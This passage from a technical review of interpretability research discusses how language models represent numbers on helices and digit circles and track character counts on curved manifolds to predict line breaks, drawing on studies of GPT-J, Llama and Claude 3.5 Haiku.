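These results are compatible with a helix, since reading along its axis gives a line, but they do not support the idea that the representation is only a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add by moving along it. This gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Even a very good linear fit leaves errors large enough to confuse neighbouring numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) also disputes the linear account, using wave-based probes that recover exact values from number embeddings. These probes scored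 zero on shuffled embeddings, so they were not simply flexible enough to fit anything.

Levy and Geva (2024) proposed a closer alternative in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, arguing that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each decimal digit on its own circle. Their probes recovered all the digits of held-out numbers 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. In most other bases, accuracy was no higher than about 20 per cent. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle recovered the exact value less than 1 per cent of the time.

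Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses these circles. In prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. For example, 375 should become 325. The model gave the exact intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An intervention based on a line succeeded in less than 1 per cent of cases. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also hold other representations of the number.

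For numbers below 100, the digit circles and the helix are nearly the same description. The circle for the units digit is exactly the helix's circle with a period of 10. The circle for the tens digit differs slightly from the helix's circle with a period of 100. It places the numbers from 30 to 39 at a single point, 108 degrees, while the helix's circle spreads them from 108 to 140.4 degrees. The tens digit alone still accounts for 97 per cent of the variance in position on the period-100 circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare decimal digits to a generalized helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

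The helix beat the baselines it was compared with on addition, but those baselines did not include a set of digit circles. The result shows that the helix is useful for predicting what a model does, but another shape might predict it just as well. Digit circles are so similar to the helix that a good fit to one will usually be a good fit to the other.

The two accounts differ in how a model might add. Rotating 133.2 degrees by another 90 degrees gives 62 without a carry. A model that adds each digit separately gets 12 from 7 + 5 and has to carry the 1 to the tens. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. If missed carries caused the low answers, those answers should have been more common when the sum needed a carry, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They attribute the errors to the model's final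 scores, which rise and fall with a period of 10 and so are also high for numbers 10 away from the answer.

That is some evidence against digit-by-digit addition in GPT-J, but other models may add differently. *Close enough?* (2026) cites research by Baeumel and others that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token.

### One calculation or many simple rules

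Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict the Clock in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, while others may respond because a number is even or has a certain last digit. No rule finds the answer alone, but many of them raise the score of 158.

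The team found that about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer were enough for Llama to compute most answers, and assigned 91 per cent of these neurons to at least one type of rule. Accuracy on the problems to which a rule applied started at 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points when the team removed all the neurons of that type. This supports the idea that the rules matter, but the researchers defined the types by looking at activity patterns, and counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped enough with the expected one. They note that their preconceptions may have influenced the categories.

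Much of this is compatible with the helix. A neuron that responds to even numbers can read the circle with a period of 2, and a neuron that responds to a range of values can combine the line with the largest circle. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features as part of a more complex mechanism. The disagreement is about whether the neurons jointly build a representation of the sum or mostly support answers independently.

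The later study of Llama-3.1-8B provides the best evidence for a shared result. Feucht and colleagues could move a sum from one task to another, which would be hard to explain if each neuron only promoted particular answers. The 28 addition neurons they identified also form separate groups that each compute the sum for one period. A single neuron's activity still looks like a simple rule, but the group writes its result to a circle that later layers can use. However, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold when steering, which suggests, as they point out, that the circles alone may not fully determine the answer.

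### Newer models and longer numbers

The periodic code has held up better in later work than the single helix. Štefánik and colleagues found that the number embeddings of models from three families shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, which makes the result slightly less striking. They also found that a probe trained on one layer of a small Llama model usually worked on its other layers, except the first and last.

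In another experiment, they steered activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer and corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and 42 per cent of division errors. The models can therefore use the pattern when someone supplies it. Because the team had to know the right answer first, the corrections do not show that a poorly formed pattern caused the original mistakes.

When a number spans several tokens, the same team could read earlier pieces of it from the activation at the last token. They recovered the piece just before the last token with 99 per cent accuracy, but hardly ever recovered a piece five tokens back. The activation thus seems to hold several overlapping short numbers, and there is no sign of one helix that extends into the billions.

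Fu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on addition and found that the length of the answer also affects what a network learns. When answers spanned several tokens, the networks learned circular representations, because each token required a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer was a single token, the result varied with the training method. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only single-token answers, where a network has more than one good way to add.

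Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described a different geometry in *The Shape of Addition*. They had Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, add three ten-digit numbers and examined its last layer as the model wrote each digit. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Within each cluster, they separated by whether the model had to carry 0, 1 or 2.

The carry appeared to vary continuously. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the amount carried to the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding this down gives the correct carry of 1. Wen and colleagues found that activations changed smoothly with this amount, and proposed that the model makes mistakes when noise pushes the amount across a whole number, which would produce digits that are off by one.

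This finding concerns the next digit the model will write, not a number it has read, so it does not contradict the helix. Clusters for the ten digits are also expected at the last layer, just before the model chooses between them. But the finding does mean that the answer helix found for two-digit sums does not fully describe addition. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) studies a transformer that multiplies and finds another shape for the carry. The transformer's activations trace out more of a ring as the number of carries grows.

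A clear periodic code does not guarantee that a model can add. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), training made the remainders of the numbers and their sum easier to read from a model's activations, but the model's accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits.

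## How were the curves for character count and line position found?

In the studies of weekdays and numbers, the quantity was a word in the prompt, so researchers knew which token to look at for the activation of "Monday" or "37". No single token gives the length of an unfinished line, so a model has to compute it from all the text since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count to predict where lines end. They first tried probes and patching but made little progress. They found the curve only after using dictionary features to identify the quantities that the model tracks.

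### The linebreaking task

Language models train on many texts with lines of limited width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. The line breaks are tokens, so a model has to predict them like any other. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a model receives only a list of integers, one per token, and the integer for "called" does not indicate that the word has six letters.

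In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". This line has 42 characters, and the limit is 50. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it and would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79. If the line mentions atomic number 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

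A model needs several counts to get this right. The token length is the number of characters in one token. The character count, i, is the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. The line width, k, is the greatest length a line may have, so the number of characters remaining is k − i. If the next word has length j, including its space, the model should break the line when

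j > k − i

In the example, j is 9 and k − i is 50 − 42 = 8.

The text never states the limit on line width, but each earlier line gives a clue to it. The first line of the example has 49 characters, so the limit is at least 49. The next word, "the", did not fit after it, so the limit is below 53. Even a perfect reader could not rule out a limit of 51 or 52, and "aluminum" would fit within either. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how well the model combines these clues.

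Linebreaking is a useful task to study because it is natural for a language model, and even very small models learn it. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which Michaud and others grouped the skills of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and found linebreaking among the top 400 groups. The text is also easy to label, because a short program can compute the character count at every token.

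### Why probes and patching failed at first

The team began without dictionary features, partly to test whether such features were useful. They later gave several reasons why this attempt went badly.

At first the researchers did not know to look for character count and line width separately, though the distinction is clear once named. They trained some probes to predict a mixture of the two, which the model does not represent cleanly. One possible mixture is the share of the line already filled, which is 84 per cent both at character 42 of a 50-character line and at character 84 of a 100-character line. A probe for this share would have to give the same answer for two very different character counts.

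The team also did not know where to look for the line width. The model represents it only on the newline tokens, which they had not expected. A probe trained at the word "called", the obvious place because the model makes its decision about "aluminum" there, would miss the width. Patching the activation at "called" would miss it too, because the line width on the earlier newline token stays unchanged.

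They also began with one-dimensional linear probes, which assume that a quantity increases along a single direction. This mistake is harder to notice than the others because a one-dimensional probe for character count scores very well, while a probe for the wrong quantity or at the wrong token usually scores badly.

### How an attribution graph identified the quantities

Gurnee and colleagues then used a crosscoder with 10 million dictionary features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) had introduced crosscoders to handle features that persist through many layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer find such a feature repeatedly, which makes the model's computation look more complicated than it is. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, separate autoencoders need 13 features to describe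 a computation that an ideal crosscoder describes with three. Gurnee and colleagues used a "weakly causal" crosscoder, in which each dictionary feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones.

They used these features to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrived at one prediction. Its nodes are the dictionary features active on the prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. Early attribution graphs could show that an attention head carried information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. This was a serious gap for linebreaking, because the model has to compare the current word with an earlier newline.

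Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to fill the gap. For each pair of tokens, an attention head computes a score

s = x_qᵀ·W·x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token that receives information, x_k is the activation at the token that may supply it, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If one writes both activations as sums of dictionary features, with directions d and activities a and b, the score becomes

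s ≈ Σ a_m·b_n·(d_mᵀ·W·d_n), summed over all pairs of features m and n

Each term belongs to one pair of features, so the largest terms show which features made the head attend where it did. The approximation leaves out a constant offset and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

In the first graph that Gurnee and colleagues computed for linebreaking, several edges ran from features on the previous newline to features that predict a new one. In the most important pair of features behind the attention to that newline, one represented a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and the other a current count of 35 to 50. Unlike the earlier probing, the graph showed that the model tracks two separate quantities, the line width on the newline and the character count on the current word. Other features in the graph represented the characters remaining and the planned next word.

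The graph also showed that several counting features were often active at once, in different amounts. At the word "called", one active feature seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55 and another to counts of 45 to 65. These ranges are rough, since the true count there is 42, which is outside the second range. If each feature stood for a separate category of line length, only one should be active at a time. The overlap suggested to the researchers that the features were dividing up a continuous curve.

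Neither the crosscoder nor the attribution graph used character counts. The researchers still chose the task, wrote the prompt and decided which prediction to explain. An attribution graph can show which quantities matter for that prediction, but it doesn't list everything else the model might represent on a curve.

### Finding out what the features mean

The researchers had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, but they could not see how the features differed by reading the texts on which each was active. For example, a feature for counts of 35 to 55 characters is active on all sorts of words. These words have nothing in common except their distance from the start of the line, which somebody reading the examples has no reason to measure.

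One group of features is active after a line that ended well before the limit, and different features respond to different amounts of leftover room. This helps predict the next word, because if a line ended with ten characters to spare, the next word must have been too long to fit. Gurnee and colleagues note that a reader might be tempted to dismiss all of these as "newline" features and miss this difference. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a later study of open models, found that automatic descriptions of position features also often sounded plausible but missed what the features tracked.

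Curve detectors had already suggested that features which "tile" a curve, each covering a short stretch, would be hard to interpret one at a time. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a researcher who tries may even find a false meaning.

The features' roles became clear only when the researchers used text in which they knew every character count. They removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

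For each dictionary feature, the team then computed its average activity at every character count:

m_f(i) = average activity of feature f over all tokens with character count i

The team looked for features whose average activation varied widely and smoothly with the character count, and found ten. Each was active over a limited range, and the ranges overlapped so that for most counts, two features were active. The ranges were wider further along the line, so the features distinguish short lengths more finely than long ones. The character ranges in the team's account of the first graph probably came partly from this later analysis, because reading examples had not revealed them.

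A feature that is active only around the middle of the range has almost no linear correlation with the character count, because its activation rises and then falls as the count increases. A search for features that increase steadily along the line would therefore have missed most of the ten.

The ten features could also be an accident of the crosscoder's training rather than a property of the model. In the artificial example that Engels and colleagues studied, an autoencoder could spread its directions around a circle in many equally good ways. For character count, however, crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count cannot go any lower, fixes the arrangement.

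The agreement was imperfect because some features had split by line width. Three of them covered roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45. One was active regardless of line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. The number of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary, although the way they cover the range seems fairly stable.

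### Extracting the curve

To see the shape underlying the ten features, the team computed a centroid μ_c from the activations after layer 2 for each character count c from 1 to 150.

A set of 150 centroids can span up to 149 dimensions, but the first six PCA components held 95 per cent of the variance. In the first three components, the centroids formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix. In the next three, they formed a more complicated twist. As with the ring of weekdays, the team did not give PCA the order, so the smooth progression from 1 to 150 comes from the model.

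The 95 per cent refers to the variance among the averages, not among individual activations. Each activation also reflects the token's meaning, grammar and context, and averaging removes most of that. The averages may also contain a little information about line width, because those for high counts come only from wide text. A count of 120 can occur only in text wrapped at 120 characters or more, whereas a count of 10 occurs at every width.

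To check the curve against the crosscoder, the researchers then reconstructed each activation from the ten character-count features alone and averaged the reconstructions for each count, much as Engels and colleagues had isolated a cluster of features for the weekdays. The resulting curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near the directions of the ten features. It resembled a smooth curve drawn from a few control points, with mixtures of two or three neighbouring features representing the counts in between.

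This agreement connects the part of the work that used no labels to the part that did. The two results are not entirely independent, because the team chose the ten features for how they varied with the count. But the crosscoder learned the features' directions without any counts, and nothing in its training required those ten directions to trace the path of 150 labelled averages.

The team also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, to identify the exact count from an activation after layer 1. The probes treat the counts as separate categories, so their training doesn't indicate that 41 is next to 42. Their root mean squared error was 5 characters, which fits the broad, overlapping ranges of the dictionary features. Six components held 82 per cent of the variance among the probes' directions, less than the 95 per cent for the centroids, but the 150 directions still lie mostly in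 a small number of dimensions.

### Why an R² of 0.985 does not show a line

Gurnee and colleagues obtained their R² of 0.985 from a single linear probe for the character count, fitted after layer 1. If ĉ is the probe's prediction for a token with count c, and c̄ is the average count, then

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

The formula contains only counts and predicted counts, so the result does not depend on how the activations vary in directions the probe ignores.

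Suppose 150 points are spaced evenly along a half circle and numbered in order from 1 to 150. A linear probe fitted to predict each point's number from its position also has an R² of about 0.985. The probe relies on the coordinate along the diameter, which increases from one end to the other, though a little more slowly near both ends. The match with the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a coincidence, but the example shows that a path can turn through 180 degrees and still give an R² this high.

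An R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about 5 characters if all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common. The 150 separate probes have about the same error, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either description. An error of 5 characters is large in the "aluminum" example, where the word exceeds the limit by only one character.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes this argument more generally. A high R² fits two hypotheses equally well. The model may have learned the quantity as a direction of its own, or it may produce many varied features, some combination of which happens to track the quantity while accounting for little of the variance. A linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity even from random non-linear features, provided there are enough of them.

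The evidence against a line must come from the dimensions that the probe leaves out. If the centroids lay on a line, one principal component would hold all of their variance, but the team needed six to reach 95 per cent. The 150 logistic probes also provide evidence against a line, because a linear probe's score can only rise or only fall along a straight line. The scores instead peaked near each probe's own count, fell on both sides, and then partly recovered further away. This recovery, which Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing", comes from the ripples in the curve.

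Researchers with labelled data can probe for a quantity without assuming that the model represents it as a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that fits several features of a labelled quantity instead of the quantity alone. For the release dates of songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, the probe added features until more of them no longer improved predictions on held-out examples. Such a probe might have kept Gurnee and colleagues from mistaking the form of the representation, but they would still have had to choose the right quantity and token.

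### Testing whether the model uses the six dimensions

The team tested the role of the curve in two ways. In the first test, they removed part of the activation at a single early layer. If the columns of a matrix V are the leading principal components of the centroids, the activation x becomes

x′ = x − V·Vᵀ·x

Removing the character-count dimensions made the model much worse at predicting the next token only when that token was a newline. The baseline was the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

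The random comparison is fairly easy to pass, since a few random dimensions of a large space usually contain very little of the variance. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more informative. The removed dimensions held much of the variation with character count, but they could also have carried unrelated information, in which case removing them should have harmed other predictions too. Gurnee and colleagues mention this risk but consider it smaller than usual here, because the character count is present at almost every token and so leaves little room for another feature to share its dimensions.

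In the second test, they changed the count instead of removing it. They took the example that ends in "also called" and replaced the contribution of the true count, 42, with that of another count c:

x* = x − μ_42 + μ_c

If the model takes the count from this part of the activation, a low enough c should make it act as if "aluminum" still fits. The team made the change at three neighbouring early layers and at both "also" and "called". They set the count at "also" six lower than at "called" to keep the two tokens consistent. They tried the full difference between the centroids and then only the part within the six-dimensional space. That part alone was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

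Gurnee and colleagues left the rest of the activation unchanged, unlike Engels and colleagues in their weekday edit. If the activations at those tokens had also contained a second, equally influential copy of the count outside the six dimensions, that copy should have weakened the effect of Gurnee and colleagues' edit.

The substitution test used a single prompt. It also does not show that the bends in the curve matter, because it compares the six-dimensional edit with an edit of the full centroid, not with a movement along one straight direction. A model that read the count from a line inside the six-dimensional space might respond in the same way. The attention heads that compare the character count with the line width provide stronger evidence that the shape matters, because their calculation uses the curve's extra dimensions.

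### Where the labels came in

The character counts entered the work at a late stage, as the following table shows.

| Step | Use of character counts | Other choices by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Training the crosscoder | None | Number of dictionary features |
| Drawing the attribution graph | None | Task, prompt and prediction to explain |
| Selecting the ten features | Average activity at each count | How smooth and how variable a feature must be |
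| Computing the centroids | One average for each count | Layer |
| Applying PCA to the centroids | None beyond those in the centroids | Number of components |
| Training the 150 probes | One category for each count | Layer |
| Removing the subspace | Directions computed from the centroids | Layer and number of dimensions |
| Substituting another count | Centroids for the old and new counts | Prompt, tokens and layers |

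The researchers relied less on the order of the counts than on the counts themselves. They needed the order to judge whether a feature's activity varied smoothly, but they did not use it to compute the centroids or the principal components. Unlike Kantamneni and Tegmark with the helix, they did not specify a period or a formula for the curve.

The steps without labels suggested that character count and line width were separate quantities, and on which tokens to find them, which the researchers had no guesses about at the start. The researchers used character counts to assemble the curve. Without the counts, they would have had to recognise ten related features among 10 million and work out their order. Gurnee and colleagues call their work an "existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that could detect such curves automatically.

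The steps that used labels were also unusually easy, because a program could compute the count for every token and wrap the same prose at any width. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time even for known continuous variables. It is difficult to apply correctly to concepts nobody knows how to express as a number.

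## What does the model do with the counting curves, and do other models have them?

To predict the line break before "aluminum", Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the character count at "called" with the line width at an earlier newline. The model represents each quantity on its own curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads compare the two by rotating one curve onto the other. Other researchers have since found similar counting curves in open models, and a study of one large Llama model found the same kind of alignment between two curves.

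### Rotating one curve onto the other

The matrix W in the earlier formula for an attention score combines two matrices, one that acts on the current token's activation and one that acts on an earlier token's. Gurnee and colleagues added 150 probes for line width to their 150 for character count, then passed the directions of both sets through the matrices of an attention head they had found in the attribution graph. They call it a boundary head because it activates features that respond when the end of a line is near.

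Before this step, the direction for count i was most similar to the direction for width k when i and k were equal, but Gurnee and colleagues report that the cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. After the boundary head's matrices were applied, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each count was most similar to a width slightly larger than itself. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width.

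A single circle is enough to see how this works. Suppose that count i lies at the angle ωi, that width k lies at the angle ωk, and that the head rotates the counts by a further ωε. The score is then

s = cos(ω(i + ε − k))

which is highest when k = i + ε. With ε = 5 and a width of 50, the score peaks at character 45. With a width of 80, it peaks at character 75, and the head needs no new weights.

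If the counts and widths lay on straight lines, the score for a given width would be a linear function of the count, so it could not peak five characters before the end of the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason for the extra dimensions. It does not prove that a model needs a curve, because a head that also had access to a constant could compute i − k from two straight lines, and that score would rise steadily as the line of text filled up. But the weights of the boundary head fit the curved solution.

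Gurnee and colleagues show that a single matrix can slide a curve along itself if the curve is made of circles with different periods, and the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves in much the same way. For most strongly curved paths, no such matrix exists.

Searching for one curve at a time would miss this step. The search might find the count curve at ordinary words and the width curve at newlines, but their directions are not very similar in the residual stream, and neither shape shows that the model compares them. They match closely only after a particular head's weights have acted on both. To explain the line break, researchers therefore need to know how the curves relate as well as their shapes.

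### Measuring the space left on the line

A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space. The first head Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters are left. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head rotates the count curve by a different amount, so their combined outputs can distinguish distances that a single head's output can't.

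The output of each head lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions. These two dimensions account for 92 per cent of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. After finding the first head, the team predicted that others must exist, because one head could not produce this curvature alone. They then found several sets of about three heads, in different layers.

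Removing the two dimensions from the activations greatly worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. The team could also change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum" by replacing the activation with the average for a different number of characters remaining. These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the result of the comparison, but the evidence for the rotation comes from the weights and probes.

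### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond to the end of the line regardless of which word comes next. Later features also depend on the next word's length. The most influential feature in the "aluminum" graph is active when the next word would not fit on the line. Its two largest inputs are a feature for the approaching end of the line and a feature for predicting "aluminum".

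Gurnee and colleagues studied the geometry behind this decision by averaging activations about 90 per cent of the way through the model, for each number of characters remaining, r, and for each length of the next token, j. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved, so one can picture r and j as the two axes of a graph. The "aluminum" example, with 8 characters remaining and a next token of 9, is the point (8, 9). The line r = j separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't, so a flat boundary is enough to decide.

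On real text, such a boundary achieved an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranks a random place where the line should break above a random place where it should not 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because the model has to guess the next word, while the test used the word that actually followed.

The perpendicular arrangement is convenient but not necessary. A model could place the two quantities in opposite directions along one axis and read off j − r, but it could then no longer recover each one separately. The account covers only the length of the most likely next token. Gurnee and colleagues expect words of several tokens to require something more, which they have not identified.

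### How attention heads build the count

The model stores the length of each token in the token's embedding. Attention heads in the first two layers add these lengths into a running total. The team focused on attention because it affected the count representation four times as much as the MLPs did.

Each of the important heads in layer 0 attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head's output depends on how much attention still goes to the newline, which gives a rough estimate of how many tokens the line contains. An average token has about four characters. For example, a head might attend to the newline for four tokens and then be able to cover eight more. While it attends to the newline, it contributes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once none of its attention goes there, the line must have at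 least 12 tokens, so the estimate becomes 12 × 4 = 48. The head also adjusts its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

These estimates are crude, but the heads switch away from the newline at different points, so the sum of their outputs is more precise. The combined output of five heads in layer 0 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads across the first two layers. The heads in layer 1 use token lengths and also refine the estimate from layer 0.

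The output of each layer 0 head lies almost along a straight line. The count curve appears only in the sum of these outputs, so someone who examined the heads separately would miss it.

The account of line width is less complete. The model seems to compute the length of each earlier line in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads, but the team doesn't know how it combines these lengths into one limit. The model might use the longest length or give more weight to recent lines.

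### Disrupting the count with "@@"

If certain heads measure a line from the last newline, drawing their attention elsewhere should disturb the count. To find a way to do this, Gurnee and colleagues examined what the counting heads did in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, some heads attended to the string "@@" instead of the previous newline. It can make sense to restart the count at this string.

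The team then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to both "@@" and the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before. For comparison, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly strings used in code or as delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}", and many of these also drew attention away from the newline.

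The effect also appeared when the team asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one could make the model wrongly choose it, but not if the part after "@@" was longer than the other text. This is consistent with the model measuring length from "@@".

This test is valuable because few people would have predicted the failure without knowing about these heads. It supports the account of where the model starts counting, but it is weaker evidence about the curve, since a model that kept its count on a straight line could make the same mistake.

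### Counting curves in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiments on it. Two attempts to find the curve in open models appeared online in early 2026, and neither was peer-reviewed. The first, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), is an unfinished draft whose only result is a plot of the count curve in Llama-3.1-8B. It also claims a finding "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic", but placeholder text follows the claim, so the draft doesn't establish any difference.

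A month later, T-Tech published a much fuller study by Sinii and Nikita Balagansky. They tested models from five families on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted a newline where one was due in 12 to 20 per cent of cases, and Gemma 2 models in 71 to 78 per cent. Size alone didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410m reached 64 per cent and the several times larger GPT-2 XL reached 20 per cent. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more.

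They then trained a linear probe for character count at every layer, and applied PCA to the centroids at the layer where the probe did best:

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
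| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models with high probe scores also had smooth curves on which the counts appeared in order. Dictionary features from existing sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 covered the curve in overlapping stretches, much as features did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers. Most of the variance among the centroids lay in three dimensions, whereas the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku took up six.

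Part of this difference may come from the setup. Gurnee and colleagues varied the line width, but T-Tech used a single width. If every line has a limit of 150 characters, a count of 100 always means 50 remain, so a probe trained for one quantity may detect the other. The curves T-Tech found could therefore mix the two quantities, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents separately. T-Tech also did not test whether the models use the curves.

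Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B. They also found the count easiest to read at layer 5, where three components accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance among the centroids. Removing these three dimensions made the model break lines much further from the correct width at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. They fitted their probe on lines of one width, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the count from the number of characters remaining either.

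They then tested whether moving the activations at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix would improve the model. They trained a small set of additional weights to do this, without training the model to predict line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6 but barely changed how well the activations fitted the helix.

The improvement does not seem to come from a cleaner helix alone, although the model does need the helix coordinates. When Todd and colleagues copied only those coordinates from either of the trained models into the original one, the error fell no further than 12.9 characters. This may be because the original model did worst when there were only a few earlier lines, where estimating the line width may have been harder than counting characters.

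### The same comparison in a larger Llama model

These studies looked for the count curve but not for the rotation that makes it useful. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They began with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'" and identified three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. Like the boundary heads, each of the three is most active over a different range, and the ranges overlap.

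The heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. The team gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third should end. The model stores the length at the delimiter that closes each string, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width at the newline. When the researchers replaced the activations at these delimiters with those from a prompt containing shorter strings, the model usually predicted an end close to the shorter length.

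For these strings, the heads compute vectors from the target length that lie on one curve, and vectors from the current position that lie on another. In two of the three heads, each position aligns best with a roughly equal length. In the third, earlier positions align with longer lengths. This is good evidence that the comparison is not unique to one model, though two of the three authors also worked on the original study. The evidence for the aligned curves comes from similarities and plots, and the team did not intervene on the curves themselves.

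Dunefsky and colleagues also used the output of these heads to search unlabelled text. The heads were active in places such as near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. They picked out these examples by hand, but did not have to guess in advance that the model would count down in a tweet.

### How a counting curve forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of synthetic text at a fixed width. An ordered curve for character count emerged fairly abruptly, just as the network began to predict line breaks accurately.

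Early in training, removing the subspace that would later hold the count had no effect. As the curve took shape, the same removal damaged the predictions more and more. This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' finding that a circle coincided with good performance in modular addition, because it tests at each stage whether the network depends on the structure. The transition also came later when the network's initial weights were smaller.

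Because the line width is fixed, the network doesn't have to infer it from earlier lines. It could break lines by comparing the count with a constant, so the experiment doesn't show how a model learns to represent the line width on a second curve and rotate the two curves into alignment.

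## Why would a model place a quantity on a circle or a rippled curve?

Language models place weekdays, numbers and character counts on curves that bend through more dimensions than the quantity seems to need. One explanation is that a model has to keep many values apart in a limited space that it also uses for everything else. Another is that the names of neighbouring months or years tend to occur together in the training text. Both explanations could apply to the same curve, but a curve that comes from the text may have no role in what the model computes.

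### Between a line and 150 directions

Suppose a model has to represent 150 character counts, and later layers can only distinguish two activations if they are at least δ apart. If the counts lie on a straight line centred on the origin, the first and last must be at least about 75δ from it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that transformers handle such a wide range of activation lengths poorly. A transformer also rescales activations to a standard length before most computations, which leaves only their directions. The directions of points on a line cover at most half a turn, however long the line is.

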